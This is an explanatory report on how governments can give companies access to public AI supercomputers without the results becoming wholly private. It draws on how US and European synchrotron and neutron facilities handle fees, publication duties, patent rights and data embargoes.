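# How public AI compute can be shared with companies without privatising the results

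## What can be privatised when a company uses a public machine

Public AI compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that governments pay for and share out among users they choose. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Some governments buy and run the machines, while others hand out vouchers for commercial cloud services. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, counts both as public compute and finds that most schemes still mainly serve researchers. But governments have begun to admit companies too, often at no charge, and a company usually wants to keep what it makes.

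The problem predates AI, as many operators of user facilities have dealt with companies for decades. User facilities are large publicly funded machines or laboratories that outside researchers apply to use, such as X-ray sources, space telescopes and scientific supercomputers. A company that uses an X-ray source still has to turn its measurements into a product, whereas one that trains an AI model on a public supercomputer leaves with most of the product.

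One example is Cosine, a British start-up whose AI systems write software for defence firms and other regulated businesses. In a press release of 16 April 2026, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, UK ministers named Cosine among six start-ups that would get free time on national AI supercomputers. Its share was 500,000 GPU-hours, worth "millions of pounds" according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026). A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, so Cosine's share is roughly a thousand chips running for three weeks. The value of a GPU-hour depends on the chip.

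Isambard-AI is a £225 million government-funded facility, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Cosine is using it to train a model named Lumen Sovereign. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI* reports that the company is building the model from scratch on its proprietary datasets, and that eleven institutions, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, have signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it. The memoranda are not contracts, so nobody has yet promised to buy anything. Cosine's web page *Sovereign AI you control* offers the model from the first quarter of 2027.

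Cosine owns its models. In return, the state's investment fund has an option to invest in the company's next funding round. The government's announcement did not include any duty to publish the model, the data or anything else.

### What a training run produces

A language model is a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access* defines them as "numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves". When a training run starts from scratch, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. Engineers then feed it text in small pieces, and for each piece the model predicts what comes next. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The chips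 repeat this for days or weeks. Engineers usually then train the model on narrower material so that it follows instructions or writes good code. Finally, they save the weights to a file.

Cosine plans two versions of Lumen Sovereign, with 200 billion and one trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the larger one would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Although the supercomputer stays in Bristol, the model file, which is the commercially valuable part, can be sent elsewhere over the network.

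A run also produces several other things, and a company can hold on to each of them in a different way.

| Output | What it is | How a company can hold on to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model, plus copies saved part-way through | Keep the file secret and sell answers from it, or license the file to customers |
| Code | The programs that prepare the data, run the training and test the result | Keep it secret or license it; copyright applies automatically |
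| Data | The text, code or measurements the model learned from, after cleaning and sorting | Keep it secret or license it, so far as the company owns it |
| Logs | Records of settings, errors and failed attempts | Keep them secret |
| Written findings | Papers, test results, descriptions of new methods | Leave them unpublished, or patent an invention before publishing |

A company can keep a model private mainly by keeping its weights secret. If it runs the model on its own servers and sells access, it never has to hand over the weights. This will be harder for Cosine, which also offers to install its models inside customers' own networks, where it must presumably rely on contracts and technical locks.

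Patents matter less than one might expect. A list of numbers, such as a model's weights, is not an invention. A new training method might be, though whether it qualifies varies by country. A patent also requires the company to describe the invention publicly, so a patented method is privately owned but not secret. In much of the world, publishing an invention before applying for a patent can forfeit the right to one, so even a company that is happy to publish has a reason to ask for a delay. Publishing results does not mean giving up ownership of inventions. Users of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, may keep title to their inventions whether or not they publish, according to the laboratory's *Differences between non-proprietary and proprietary research*.

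Training data are hard to share because a company often doesn't own all of them and can't publish what belongs to someone else. GENCI, the French national supercomputing agency, explains in *Pleias 1.0* that the makers of the Pleias 1.0 language models, trained on France's public Jean Zay supercomputer, avoided this problem by using only open data under licences that permit redistribution. A rule that every user must publish its training data would hardly burden them, but it would probably drive Cosine away.

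Other researchers might miss the logs most, because the logs show which settings failed. Without them, a second team may use public compute hours finding out the same thing.

Some companies publish the model itself. Domyn (2026), an Italian AI company, trained its 10-billion-parameter Domyn Small on Leonardo, a public supercomputer, and released it with open weights. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, though its licence may restrict their use. Domyn's MIT licence restricts very little, so others may change the model and sell the result. Open weights still fall far short of an open project, because outsiders can run and adapt the model without learning what data it was trained on. Domyn also markets the openness to businesses that want to own their AI, so it might well have published the weights even if it hadn't used a public machine.

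### Who gets time, what they pay and what they must release

Arguments about companies on public machines tend to run three decisions together, and much of the confusion goes away once they are apart.

A selection panel decides each project's allocation, the amount of machine time it receives. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, the British fund's description of its programme, lists four criteria: strategic relevance to UK capability, a path to growth, technical quality and research ambition, and a real need for compute. Willingness to publish isn't one of them. A panel could add it, which would favour companies willing to publish without obliging them to do so afterwards.

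Companies may use the machine for free or pay one of two main kinds of fee. Full cost recovery is meant to cover what the use costs the facility, while the market price is what a commercial provider would charge for the same time. The two can be far apart. If an hour on a public chip costs the operator £2 and a cloud company would charge £4, a company paying full cost recovery takes nothing out of the operator's budget but still gets its computing at half price. For Cosine, "millions of pounds" for 500,000 hours means at least £4 an hour, but the cost to Bristol of supplying those hours may be quite different.

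A release condition requires a company to publish named outputs (findings, data, code or model weights) in return for access. If a condition covers only findings, the company can publish a paper on its model and keep the weights. The timing of release can also vary. Facilities that collect scientific data often allow an embargo, a fixed period in which only the project team may use its data, after which the data become public. Astronomers call this an exclusive access period.

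Many user facilities tie the price of access to whether the results are made public. Non-proprietary users must make their results public and normally pay nothing, while proprietary users keep their results private and normally pay a fee. Cosine has free access and can also keep its results private. The deal may still be a good one, but its justification has to be something other than publication or payment.

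### What the public can get back

A public return is whatever the public gets for subsidised access. There are quite a few candidates:

- Published results, which can include the model. In the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), a contest for training a large European model, the winner gets up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, and the Commission expects open models in exchange.
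- A fee.
- An equity stake, so that the state shares in the profit if the company does well.
- A service, such as free use of the finished model by hospitals or universities.
- Indirect benefits such as jobs, tax revenue and a domestic supplier that a foreign government can't cut off.

In return for GPU-hours, Britain has taken something weaker than equity. The fund has rights of first refusal with "a number of" its compute recipients, which the UK government presents as a way of making sure the public captures value from national resources. These rights let the fund take up a deal before others can, though the state would still have to pay for its shares. A right could be worth a great deal if a start-up takes off and the fund invests early at a good price. But ministers announced no price or terms for the rights, and the fund gets nothing from a right it never uses.

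The public can also end up buying a service. Sovereign AI also runs a procurement scheme of up to £180 million, in which government bodies become early customers of AI start-ups and the suppliers keep their intellectual property. That may be a sensible way to buy software, but it isn't a return on compute, because the state pays for the product separately.

### Why governments want companies on these machines

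Governments share public compute with companies mainly as industrial policy. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* treats compute as a precondition of "scientific excellence, industrial competitiveness, and sovereign capability". Technology Secretary Liz Kendall promised British founders in April that they would never have to choose between their ambition and their home. The worry is that start-ups can't afford enough chips, so they move abroad, sell to a larger firm or never try. The government describes large-scale infrastructure as "the binding constraint on progress" in the fields it picked.

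The EU makes a similar argument. When it first opened its supercomputers to AI start-ups, research commissioner Iliana Ivanova said this would put them "in pole position globally", as quoted in Sifted's *EU will allow European AI startups to use supercomputers to train*. The European Commission (2024) later proposed "privileged access" for start-ups. In January 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, cleared the way for much larger AI facilities, citing industrial strength and technological autonomy. EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and European countries buy supercomputers, already oversees 19 "AI factories" that offer small companies and start-ups free support, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

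Skills are another reason. Training a model teaches a team things it can't learn from reading, and the engineers take that experience to their next employer. The Finnish company Silo AI developed its first large language models on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. LUMI's operators say that dozens of European companies have used it. Silo told Sifted that training there had been extremely expensive because the machine doesn't use Nvidia's chips, the industry standard. The American chipmaker AMD bought Silo in 2024, so the company is no longer Finnish-owned, but its engineers keep the skills they gained.

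An idle chip-hour can't be recovered, so an operator gives up little by letting a company use spare capacity. This is a good argument for accepting short jobs that can wait, but it doesn't fit an award like Cosine's, since the government calls each award "a deliberate deployment of national compute".

LUMI's operators report that using the machine helped DigiFarm, a Norwegian farming-technology company, get its product to market six months sooner. They also report that Syncable, a Danish start-up, developed faster and at lower cost on LUMI than on the commercial cloud services where it had been training its models. The operators chose these success stories, and nobody has compared the two firms with similar ones that got no time on LUMI. Syncable was already training its models before it moved, so its gain from LUMI was largely a saving on computing costs.

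### Why others object

If a company would have trained the model anyway, public compute hours only add to its profits, and the public has paid for an asset it doesn't own. If the company couldn't have trained it otherwise, the subsidy has at least produced a new model. Governments rarely know which is the case. A firm like Cosine, which had raised only $8 million from investors, is more likely to have needed the subsidy than a large technology company.

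Davies and Vipra warn that voucher schemes risk "simply subsidising incumbent companies", since the money goes to existing cloud providers. They worry that spending on publicly run AI machines, the type Cosine is using, will entrench monopolies unless governments also act on the wider market. This concern applies even when the user is a tiny start-up, because Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia's chips. They aren't against company access, and they list support for the domestic AI industry among the things such machines do well. They advise governments to "explore conditionality", meaning to consider attaching conditions to the use of public compute.

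The other objection is that every hour a company uses on a busy machine is an hour that an open research project doesn't get. The Commission's plan for AI factories came with no extra funding and relied on a "redeployment" of resources from other EuroHPC projects, according to Science|Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’ in bid to give start-ups access*. The article predicted trouble with scientists if money moved away from research machines, but it was written before anyone could count the research projects that lost out. New machines built for AI weaken the objection somewhat, though scientists want time on those as well.

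Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, describe governments looking for ways to get compute to "public-goods-creating entities". The phrase is useful because it focuses on what the user produces rather than what kind of organisation it is. A university group that files patents and keeps its logs private may have a weaker claim than it thinks, while a company that publishes its weights and data may well qualify.

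## How US X-ray and neutron sources charge companies that keep results secret

The US Department of Energy's X-ray and neutron sources set the price of access by whether the user publishes the results. Any user that wants to keep them secret, even a university, pays the full cost.

Most of the X-ray sources are synchrotrons, in which electrons circle a ring at close to the speed of light and give off extremely bright X-rays. These travel down beamlines to separate experiment stations. A drug company might use a synchrotron to see how a candidate drug sits in a protein, and a battery maker to see what happens inside a battery as it charges. Neutron sources have similar uses, but neutrons are better than X-rays at finding light atoms such as hydrogen.

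The department owns these machines, but contractors run the laboratories that house them. A company signs its contract with the contractor, using a template the department wrote. Some laboratories allow minor changes, but substantive ones need approval from a department official, which will probably delay access, according to a notice on the template. SLAC, a laboratory in California, allows no changes, according to its *DOE Non-Proprietary User Agreement Required to Access National User Facilities* (2022).

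SLAC tells its users that, by default, the US government owns the intellectual property people generate at government facilities. A class patent waiver gives up most of that claim in advance for a whole group of users, so companies needn't negotiate one by one. The Department of Energy approved such a waiver for free users in 1983 and another for paying users in 1991. It later replaced both with broader waivers numbered 2008, each with a model contract attached.

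### Free time for users who intend to publish

A battery maker that wants free beam time at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), the synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory, signs the non-proprietary contract and submits a proposal in one of three rounds a year. Under the *Comprehensive APS Beam Time Access Policy* (Vanni, 2025), reviewers score the proposal for impact (45%), the quality of the research plan (35%) and how much the work needs this particular facility (20%). A committee then allocates beam time based on the scores, feasibility, student involvement and comments from beamline staff.

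If the battery maker gets beam time, it pays nothing for that time or for any agreed collaboration with the laboratory's scientists. It covers its own costs, and the laboratory may bill it for extras such as special supplies or work outside normal hours.

The Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights* for non-proprietary users sets out what the company must do in return. The company must intend to publish its results in the open scientific literature. An abstract of the project is public from the start, and the company delivers a final report that contains no secrets. The government gets "unlimited rights" in the technical data the project produces, so it may use or disclose them for any purpose and let others do the same. The company and the laboratory also show each other any article 14 days before publication. Each can comment on the other's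 article but cannot veto it.

To own an invention, the company must report it within six months and claim it within a year after that. The government then gets a royalty-free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. SLAC interprets this licence narrowly, as letting government laboratories use the invention for research but not sell anything. The government also holds "march-in rights", which allow it to make the owner license the invention to others if, for example, the owner isn't trying to bring it into use. A firm with exclusive rights to sell the invention in the US must generally manufacture it there.

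A user with free access can make money from what it finds. The Department of Energy's *General Policy for Pricing and Charging for Materials and Services* (2026), a proposed regulation, justifies free access partly on the ground that non-proprietary results are "not subject to ownership". That is true of the published findings, but users can own patents on their inventions.

The free contract is only for research that advances the state of the art in the user's field, not work towards a specific commercial end result such as a marketable product. Cosine's training run on Isambard-AI ends in a product, so it would probably fail this test even if the company published the weights. The laboratory should also consider moving a project to a commercial contract if it goes on for a long time or takes up a lot of the facility. The department set no threshold for duration or share of the facility,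 so the laboratory has to judge.

### Paid time for users who want secrecy

Paying companies follow a different route at the National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II), on Long Island. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *NSLS-II Proprietary Research Policy and Procedure* (2026) requires a signed proprietary contract, a statement of work that reveals no secrets, and a proposal, which the company can submit at any time. The facility's director, or someone the director names, decides without a peer-review panel, based on the research's value and the beamline's availability. Approved proposals get priority for beam time, so paying companies get a quicker route as well as secrecy. Berkeley Lab, by contrast, sends paid proposals for its nanoscience facility, the Molecular Foundry, through peer review.

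The Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights* sets the terms for proprietary users. A company may mark the data it produces as proprietary, and the government may then not disclose them to anyone outside the government and the contractor. The company must still provide a non-secret report on the work and any data that staff need for health and safety. The government gains unlimited rights in any data left at the facility when the contract ends, even data marked proprietary, so the company must remove whatever it wants to keep secret.

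Inventions come with far fewer conditions. The government gets no general licence and no march-in rights, and the company can manufacture wherever it likes. The company only has to report its inventions and license anything it builds into the machine. Foreign companies can sign the same contract if other laws permit it.

The department gave several reasons for asking so little. Paying users fund their own experiments and don't draw on the laboratory's expertise, and their fees reduce what the government spends on running the facility. Another reason is that, in the department's experience, these users don't invent anything at the machine. They measure a material, or confirm research they have already done at home. This is the reason to watch when anyone proposes the same contract for public AI compute. A company that trains a model does the valuable part on the machine, so a government that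 copied these terms would be signing away much more than the Department of Energy does. (The department also counted it as a public benefit that the company can "advance its own commercial interests", which is a benefit to the company.)

### Private inputs, public results

A user can bring confidential information to a free experiment but can't keep the resulting data private. If the battery maker has a secret recipe for its electrodes, the non-proprietary contract lets it mark the recipe as proprietary data, which the laboratory must protect for an agreed number of years. The recipe has to be a trade secret that the company developed at its own expense and outside the contract. The proposed 2026 regulation makes the same distinction, since it defines proprietary research by whether the user intends to publish the results.

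The template lets laboratories be stricter and refuse secret material altogether, and Berkeley Lab requires all incoming data in free projects at the Molecular Foundry to be non-proprietary. But the general principle would suit AI companies that can't publish their training data, since they could train on it and still count as non-proprietary users if they released the results.

Classified research counts as non-proprietary if the user can publish it in classified journals, even though the public can't read them. Laboratories under the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons, must charge full cost even to users who publish, because Congress changed the law in the defence act for fiscal year 2025.

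Users must decide whether to keep their results secret before they see their data. At APS, each ordinary proposal is either entirely proprietary or entirely non-proprietary (Davey 2017, *Identification of Proprietary Beam Time*). For a proprietary experiment, a staff member posts a form at the beamline and logs the start and end times, and the company pays for all the time in between, including time spent aligning samples. If users could decide afterwards, a company could take free time, look at the results, and pay only for those worth keeping secret.

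### Secret work with laboratory staff

Proprietary users can't do research with the laboratory's scientists. Staff may give technical help, and may operate the equipment if training the user would take too long or put the machine at risk.

The reason is the ownership of inventions. When laboratory scientists join a free project, each side keeps its own inventions and both share the joint ones, and since the results are public anyway there is little to dispute. In a secret project the company expects to own everything. If a government-funded scientist contributes an idea, the laboratory has a claim to the invention, and the company gets public expertise that it hasn't paid for in the hourly rate. The proprietary contract has no terms for dealing with either problem.

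Companies that want secret joint work need either a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), negotiated for each project, or a Strategic Partnership Project, in which an outside customer pays the laboratory to do work for it. Argonne National Laboratory points users to both. A CRADA is slower because the parties may have to settle which existing patents each side brings, who can exploit the results in which field, and how the US economy will benefit. The department also worried that the exclusive licences that come with CRADAs could restrict access to a laboratory's inventions and make it harder for other users to work in the same area, so it kept the simple contracts for simple cases.

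The rules at US X-ray and neutron sources are relevant to AI compute programmes, which often provide engineers' help along with the chips. Under those rules, a company that wants help with the research itself must either publish its results or negotiate terms.

### Brookhaven's Open Data contract

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Open Data User Agreement* (2009) is a third kind of contract, between the other two. The user pays full cost and keeps its inventions free of the government's licence and march-in rights, as a proprietary user does. But the government gets unlimited rights in the data, and the user brings any secret data into the facility at its own risk.

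| | Non-proprietary | Open Data (Brookhaven) | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free, apart from unusual extras | Full cost recovery | Full cost recovery |
| Who approves the project | Usually a peer-review panel | The facility's director | The director at NSLS-II; a panel at some other facilities |
| Results | User must intend to publish; government may disclose the data | No duty to publish; government may disclose the data | User may keep them private |
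| User's inventions | User may own them; government gets a free licence and march-in rights | User may own them; government gets neither | User may own them; government gets neither |

Under this contract, the company gives up secrecy and gets no discount. That might suit a firm that cares about patents and not much about the measurements behind them. The laboratory may also have chosen these terms, since the department lets a laboratory refuse secrecy for new data when its own research programme needs them. Either way, the contract separates patent rights from secrecy. A programme for AI compute could likewise charge a company, let it keep its inventions and still insist on access to its logs.

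### What a day of beam time costs

NSLS-II charged proprietary users $790 an hour in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. A full day of beam time cost $18,960, or $20,540 with the two hours the laboratory usually adds for setting up and taking down. The laboratory bills a full hour once a user goes more than five minutes into it. Companies pay 60 days ahead and still owe the money if they cancel with less than a week's notice, but they owe nothing for time when the ring or the beamline is down.

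The rule behind the rate is in the Department of Energy's *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2026), an internal order in force since August. Full cost has three parts:

- direct costs, which the laboratory can trace to the job;
- indirect costs, which are a share of general overheads;
- a federal administrative charge of 1% on top of the other two.

The 1% has to cover the department's administration, depreciation of buildings and equipment, and interest on the money invested in them. By law the department can't charge separately for depreciation or interest, so the price leaves out nearly all of the construction cost. Domestic small businesses, universities and non-profits don't have to pay the 1%.

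Suppose a synchrotron costs $120 million a year to run and has 30 beamlines, each available for 5,000 hours a year. The hours are realistic, since the Advanced Photon Source normally agrees to deliver 5,000, according to its *Upgraded APS Update* (2025). The operating cost is then $800 per beamline-hour, and the administrative charge adds $8. If the machine cost $900 million to build and lasts 30 years, construction adds $30 million a year, or another $200 an hour, before any interest. The company pays $808 an hour for something that costs the public over $1,000.

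New facilities can charge even less. While a facility is adding beamlines, the department lets it base its rate on what an hour would cost at its planned capacity, so that the first few paying users don't bear the cost of unused capacity. NSLS-II seems to have had some such relief until recently. In a February 2025 letter, *FY 2025 NSLS-II Proprietary Usage Rate*, Gordon (2025) told the facility's director that the department now considered construction complete and wanted to move to full cost recovery over three years. From fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the laboratory should calculate the rate from the total operating budget and the number of beamlines in operation. Gordon expected the rate to increase, so $790 is probably below full cost even by the department's own definition.

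The price has risen sharply. Brookhaven National Laboratory charged $113.50 an hour for its previous synchrotron from October 2012, according to its *General Information*. The new machine is far brighter, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a small company that budgeted at the old rate would have fallen well short.

These charges are not based on a market price. The question of a market price seldom comes up for synchrotron beams, which have hardly any commercial market, but it does for GPU-hours, which anyone can rent. The department's existing regulation, as reproduced in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, sets the price of certain sales at full cost or the commercial price, "whichever is higher", with exceptions allowed. The 2026 proposal would drop that comparison and leave full cost as the general rule. The older wording may be the better model for a public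 AI supercomputer, because it would close the gap between full cost and the cloud price.

### How much of the use is proprietary

Very little of the research at these facilities seems to be proprietary, though the laboratories tend to describe the share in words rather than numbers. Brookhaven describes the "vast majority" of research at NSLS-II as public, and Berkeley Lab describes nearly all user projects at the Molecular Foundry as non-proprietary. Neither gives a percentage or a year, so these descriptions can't be used to compare facilities or identify a trend.

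Argonne could produce better figures for the share of APS beam time that users paid for in any year, because it tags every experiment as proprietary or non-proprietary and logs the hours. Industry's share of beam time would differ, since companies that publish use the free contract and universities may use the paid one.

Fees for proprietary beam time total less than about $200 million a year. When the department cut its administrative charge on work for outside customers from 3% to 1%, it estimated that they would save about $4 million a year, based on the volume of work in 2022. If two percentage points equal $4 million, the work subject to the charge came to about $200 million. That total also includes sponsored research and CRADAs, so fees for proprietary beam time are probably a small part of it.

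The fees add little to a facility's budget. Since the rate is an average cost, a facility that sells 2% of its hours recovers about 2% of its running costs. The main reason to charge is to stop companies from getting secrecy for free and to give those that could publish a reason to do so.

The low share doesn't show that companies are willing to publish. The price may put some off, others may do their secret work elsewhere, and some may take the free contract and never publish.

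### What happens to users who never publish

The model contract has no clause that compels users to publish, although laboratories describe publication as a firm duty. SLAC, for example, tells its users that they will be "under obligation to publish" in accordance with the contract. The phrase "intend to publish" is part of the waiver's description of the users it covers, and the contract's article on publications covers only advance copies and the use of the laboratory's name in advertising. The contract sets no deadline for publishing and no fine for failing to publish, and it has no provision for charging users later for time they received free.

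A user that never publishes must still provide the public abstract and the final report, though the contract doesn't fix how detailed the report must be. The government has unlimited rights in the data, but the user has to hand over only the data that the project's description lists or that staff need for their work or safety. If the description lists none, the government may hold rights in data that it never receives. The same weakness could affect AI, since NERSC's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), the contract at one of the department's supercomputing centres, follows the same template.

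Either side can end the contract with 30 days' notice, so a laboratory could drop a user who abused it. The more realistic penalty is a worse chance of getting time on the next proposal, but reviewers at APS don't score past publications. They do score the new proposal's likely impact, partly by the probability of publication in a leading journal. Work with a very high probability of "technological/societal impact" can also get the top mark, so a company with a promising product could score well even if reviewers don't expect a paper.

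Past behaviour can still count informally. Beamline staff may comment on an investigator's past performance, and the committee that allocates time considers their comments. Users must also send Argonne citations for everything they publish from their work there, so staff can check whether a returning user has published anything. Vanni's policy doesn't require them to check, and a one-time user loses nothing by not publishing.

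Brookhaven requires yearly reports from partner users, who contribute equipment or staff to NSLS-II and get beam time under a longer agreement. Under Brookhaven National Laboratory's *NSLS-II Partner User (PU) Agreement* (2025), partner users who perform poorly for a sustained period can lose beam time or, in extreme cases, the agreement. Even proprietary users, who pay to keep their results secret, must submit a yearly statement of what the work did for the company. They can ask for it to be kept confidential, and the laboratory uses it when reviewing proposals. At APS, by contrast, users who get free beam time face no set penalty for failing to report.

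It is hard to say how often free users publish their results, although Argonne could find out by matching its beam-time records against its publications database. Academics mostly want to publish anyway because their careers depend on it, so the weakness of the duty to publish probably does little harm in their case. Companies have less reason to publish, and their compliance depends largely on good faith and the wish to be invited back. Some European facilities depend less on users' intentions because they release the data themselves after a fixed period.

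## How European X-ray and neutron sources release data after an embargo

Most European X-ray and neutron sources keep the data from free experiments and make them public on a set date, usually three years later. The public gets the measurements even if the user never writes a paper. A company that wants to keep its data private has to buy its beam time.

The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble is an X-ray source run by 22 partners. The Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL), also in Grenoble, is a neutron source. European XFEL, near Hamburg, makes X-ray flashes short enough to follow a chemical reaction. According to ILL's *Data Management*, ILL was the first international user facility to publish a scientific data policy, in 2011. ESRF adopted one in 2015 and revised it in 2023, and European XFEL's current rules took effect in January 2025.

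### How the release works

A chemist who applies for a free week at ESRF must accept the data policy when she applies, so she agrees to the eventual release of her data before she collects any.

During the experiment, the detector's files go into ESRF's storage. The beamline's software adds metadata, such as the instrument and its settings. An electronic logbook records commands and errors, and the chemist can add notes. ESRF then archives the files for at least ten years and lists the experiment in an online catalogue. It also gives the data a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference like those journals give to articles. The chemist should create a DOI for any data she uses in a paper, but if she doesn't, ESRF's system creates one for the experiment.

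At the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF), only the research team can open its data files for the first three years. The ESRF says the files are then "automatically made public". Their CC BY licence lets anyone reuse them for any purpose, including a commercial one, as long as they credit the source.

At the US sources, little reaches the public unless the user writes something. ESRF releases the data automatically after an embargo, and the user has to act only to delay the release or bring it forward. The release date stays the same even if she loses interest or her company goes bankrupt.

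But a facility can only release data it has kept, and many keep little. *Guidelines on best practices implementing the PaNOSC data policy framework* (Götz, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) includes a survey of facilities around the world. Brookhaven's NSLS-II kept users' data for one year, the Advanced Photon Source did not guarantee archival storage, and SLAC left storage to its users. An American laboratory copying the European rule would first have to build an archive.

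### Who owns the raw data

The European policies mostly avoid the question of who owns raw data. PaN-data Europe, the project behind the common template that many facilities started from, noted "controversial views" about whether the data belong to universities or to individual researchers. Funding complicates the question further. ExPaNDS's *Guidance Note Data Policy Framework*, written for a group of national facilities, points out that most experiments have two funders, one paying for the machine and another for the user's research, and that both may have rules about data.

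ESRF calls itself the custodian of the raw data. Under ILL's *Users policy*, users acknowledge that their raw data are public, with access restricted during the embargo. European XFEL's *Scientific Data Policy of the European X-Ray Free-Electron Laser Facility GmbH* (2023) has the most careful wording. Every member of the team gives XFEL an irrevocable right to store the data and publish them openly, "without prejudice to the question of ownership".

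XFEL's approach seems the best of the three, because a facility needs only permission to release data, not ownership, and it can get that permission from everyone at the start.

The facilities can also use the data before the embargo ends. For example, ESRF staff may use all experimental data to develop algorithms, and XFEL may use the data to improve its performance.

### How long the embargo lasts

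Facilities settled on a three-year embargo because that is the usual length of a PhD. Few seem to have tested whether teams need that long. Some German facilities allow five years.

| | ESRF | ILL | European XFEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Three years | Three years, or five if nobody asks for the data | Three years after the team's last beam time |
| Extension | The lead researcher asks the scientific directors | Automatic for the two extra years | The lead researcher writes to the management board, which decides at its own discretion |
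| What opens | Raw data, metadata and the experiment report | Raw data and metadata | Metadata and a selection of the data |
| Exempt | Paid beam time | Paid beam time | Paid beam time |

ILL added its two extra years because it expected a large number of extension requests. The rule does outsiders little harm, because data stay closed longer only if nobody has asked to see them.

XFEL's embargo can run well past three years. If a team has beam time in March 2025 and again in March 2026 under the same proposal, all of its data stay closed until March 2029, four years after the first visit. The European Spallation Source, a neutron source under construction in Sweden, limits its embargo to six years. Its *FAIR data policy* (2023) sets a standard embargo of three years, and the lead researcher can request up to three more.

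ESS will publish the team's names, the proposal's title and abstract, and the sample's composition as soon as it has scheduled the experiment, without waiting for the embargo to end. A company that needs to keep secret which material it is working on therefore couldn't use free beam time there.

### What the release leaves out

Before raw detector files can yield a finding, the team has to correct them for the detector's quirks, throw out failed runs and fit a model to the rest. Most of that work stays with the team. McBirnie, Matthews and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten national facilities for *Final Data Policy Framework for Photon and Neutron RIs*, and one of them said, "Raw data becomes openly accessible after the embargo, results do not." ESRF's revised policy allows for processed data in its public catalogue, but ESRF's *10 years of Open Data management effort* (2024), a staff presentation,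 still includes a slide with the question of where the processed data are.

The release rules mostly don't cover analysis code either. XFEL "strongly encouraged" authors to share their scripts and software but did not require it. It does not normally open the full proposal, the experiment report or the logbook to outsiders. Users also keep their know-how, such as how to grow a crystal good enough to measure, unless they choose to write it down.

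XFEL also holds back most of its raw data, because it produces so much that it considers general access to the full set unfeasible. Instead it opens "reduced data", a smaller selection that the lead researcher finalises, normally within six months of the experiment. The contents therefore depend partly on the user's goodwill, although the opening date does not.

The rule is therefore a fairly small burden for a company with free beam time, because the raw files are worth much less without the sample and the analysis. In AI training, however, the files left on the operator's disks include the weights, which are the product. A public supercomputer that copied ESRF's rule word for word would be publishing companies' models, which is a far bigger demand than any synchrotron makes.

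### Paid beam time

According to ESRF's *Our services*, paid access is "by far the most popular" route among its industrial users. The free route takes six to nine months and requires them to publish both data and results, according to ESRF's overview for industry.

A paying company describes its problem, and ESRF sends a quotation and, if the company wants one, a non-disclosure agreement. The company can then:

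- bring its samples and run the experiment itself;
- post the samples and get the data back;
- run the experiment over the internet, though only for crystals of large molecules such as proteins;
- hand over the whole job, so that ESRF staff plan the experiment, run it and explain the results.

ESRF charges fixed prices for routine samples sent by post. It charges €120 to measure a protein crystal and €150 for small-angle scattering, which shows the size and shape of particles. It quotes a price for everything else. US laboratories publish an hourly rate and the cost rule behind it, but ESRF doesn't seem to publish either, so it is hard to tell whether its fees are set to recover its full costs or whether it charges as much as customers will pay.

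ESRF doesn't appear to publish the share of beam time it sells, either, but it reports more than 300 industrial clients in 35 countries. Slides ESRF prepared some years ago put its income from industrial services at €1.5 million a year. *LEAPS Data Strategy + Open Science* (Götz, 2025) gives a combined operating budget of over €700 million for the 19 facilities in LEAPS, the league of European X-ray sources. That averages about €37 million each, and ESRF is one of the largest, so industrial fees probably covered less than 4% of its costs. As in the US, the money is a minor reason to sell time. The same slides also list impact, staff careers and the scientific interest of real industrial samples as reasons.

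The biggest difference from the US is that ESRF sells its scientists' help with the research itself, which the standard American contract for proprietary users doesn't allow. This suits small firms that have never used a synchrotron. It also raises the question of who owns the staff's ideas, which the American rule avoids and ESRF's terms and conditions presumably address.

Data from paid beam time stay closed. ESRF treats them as "under embargo forever" unless the payer asks to open them, and its *Publication rules* don't oblige buyers of beam time to publish anything. CELLS's *Data policy* (2023), which covers the ALBA synchrotron near Barcelona, gives the client exclusive ownership. The fee is more or less all the public gets in return for these experiments.

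### How often users delay the release, and how often anyone uses the data

Users have hardly ever asked for longer embargoes. ILL's scientific director received one request in the first seven years of the policy, though Götz and colleagues acknowledge that ILL's automatic two-year extension may explain this. ESRF has no automatic extension, and it had also received only one request by May 2021. But it began applying its policy on beamlines in 2016, so the earliest embargoes had ended only about two years before. The national facilities also told McBirnie and colleagues that researchers rarely, if ever, asked for extensions.

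The most obvious explanation is that three years is enough, but users may also not expect anyone to look at their data, or may not know the rule. ILL rewrote its policy in 2017 partly because too few people understood it. These counts are also five years old, from a time when far fewer embargoes had run out.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the datasets that have opened. ESRF recorded about 1,026,000 datasets from 2020 to 2022, and the standard embargo on all of them had ended by the end of 2025. The number now open should be somewhat lower, since some datasets may come from paid beam time and a few teams may have received extensions.

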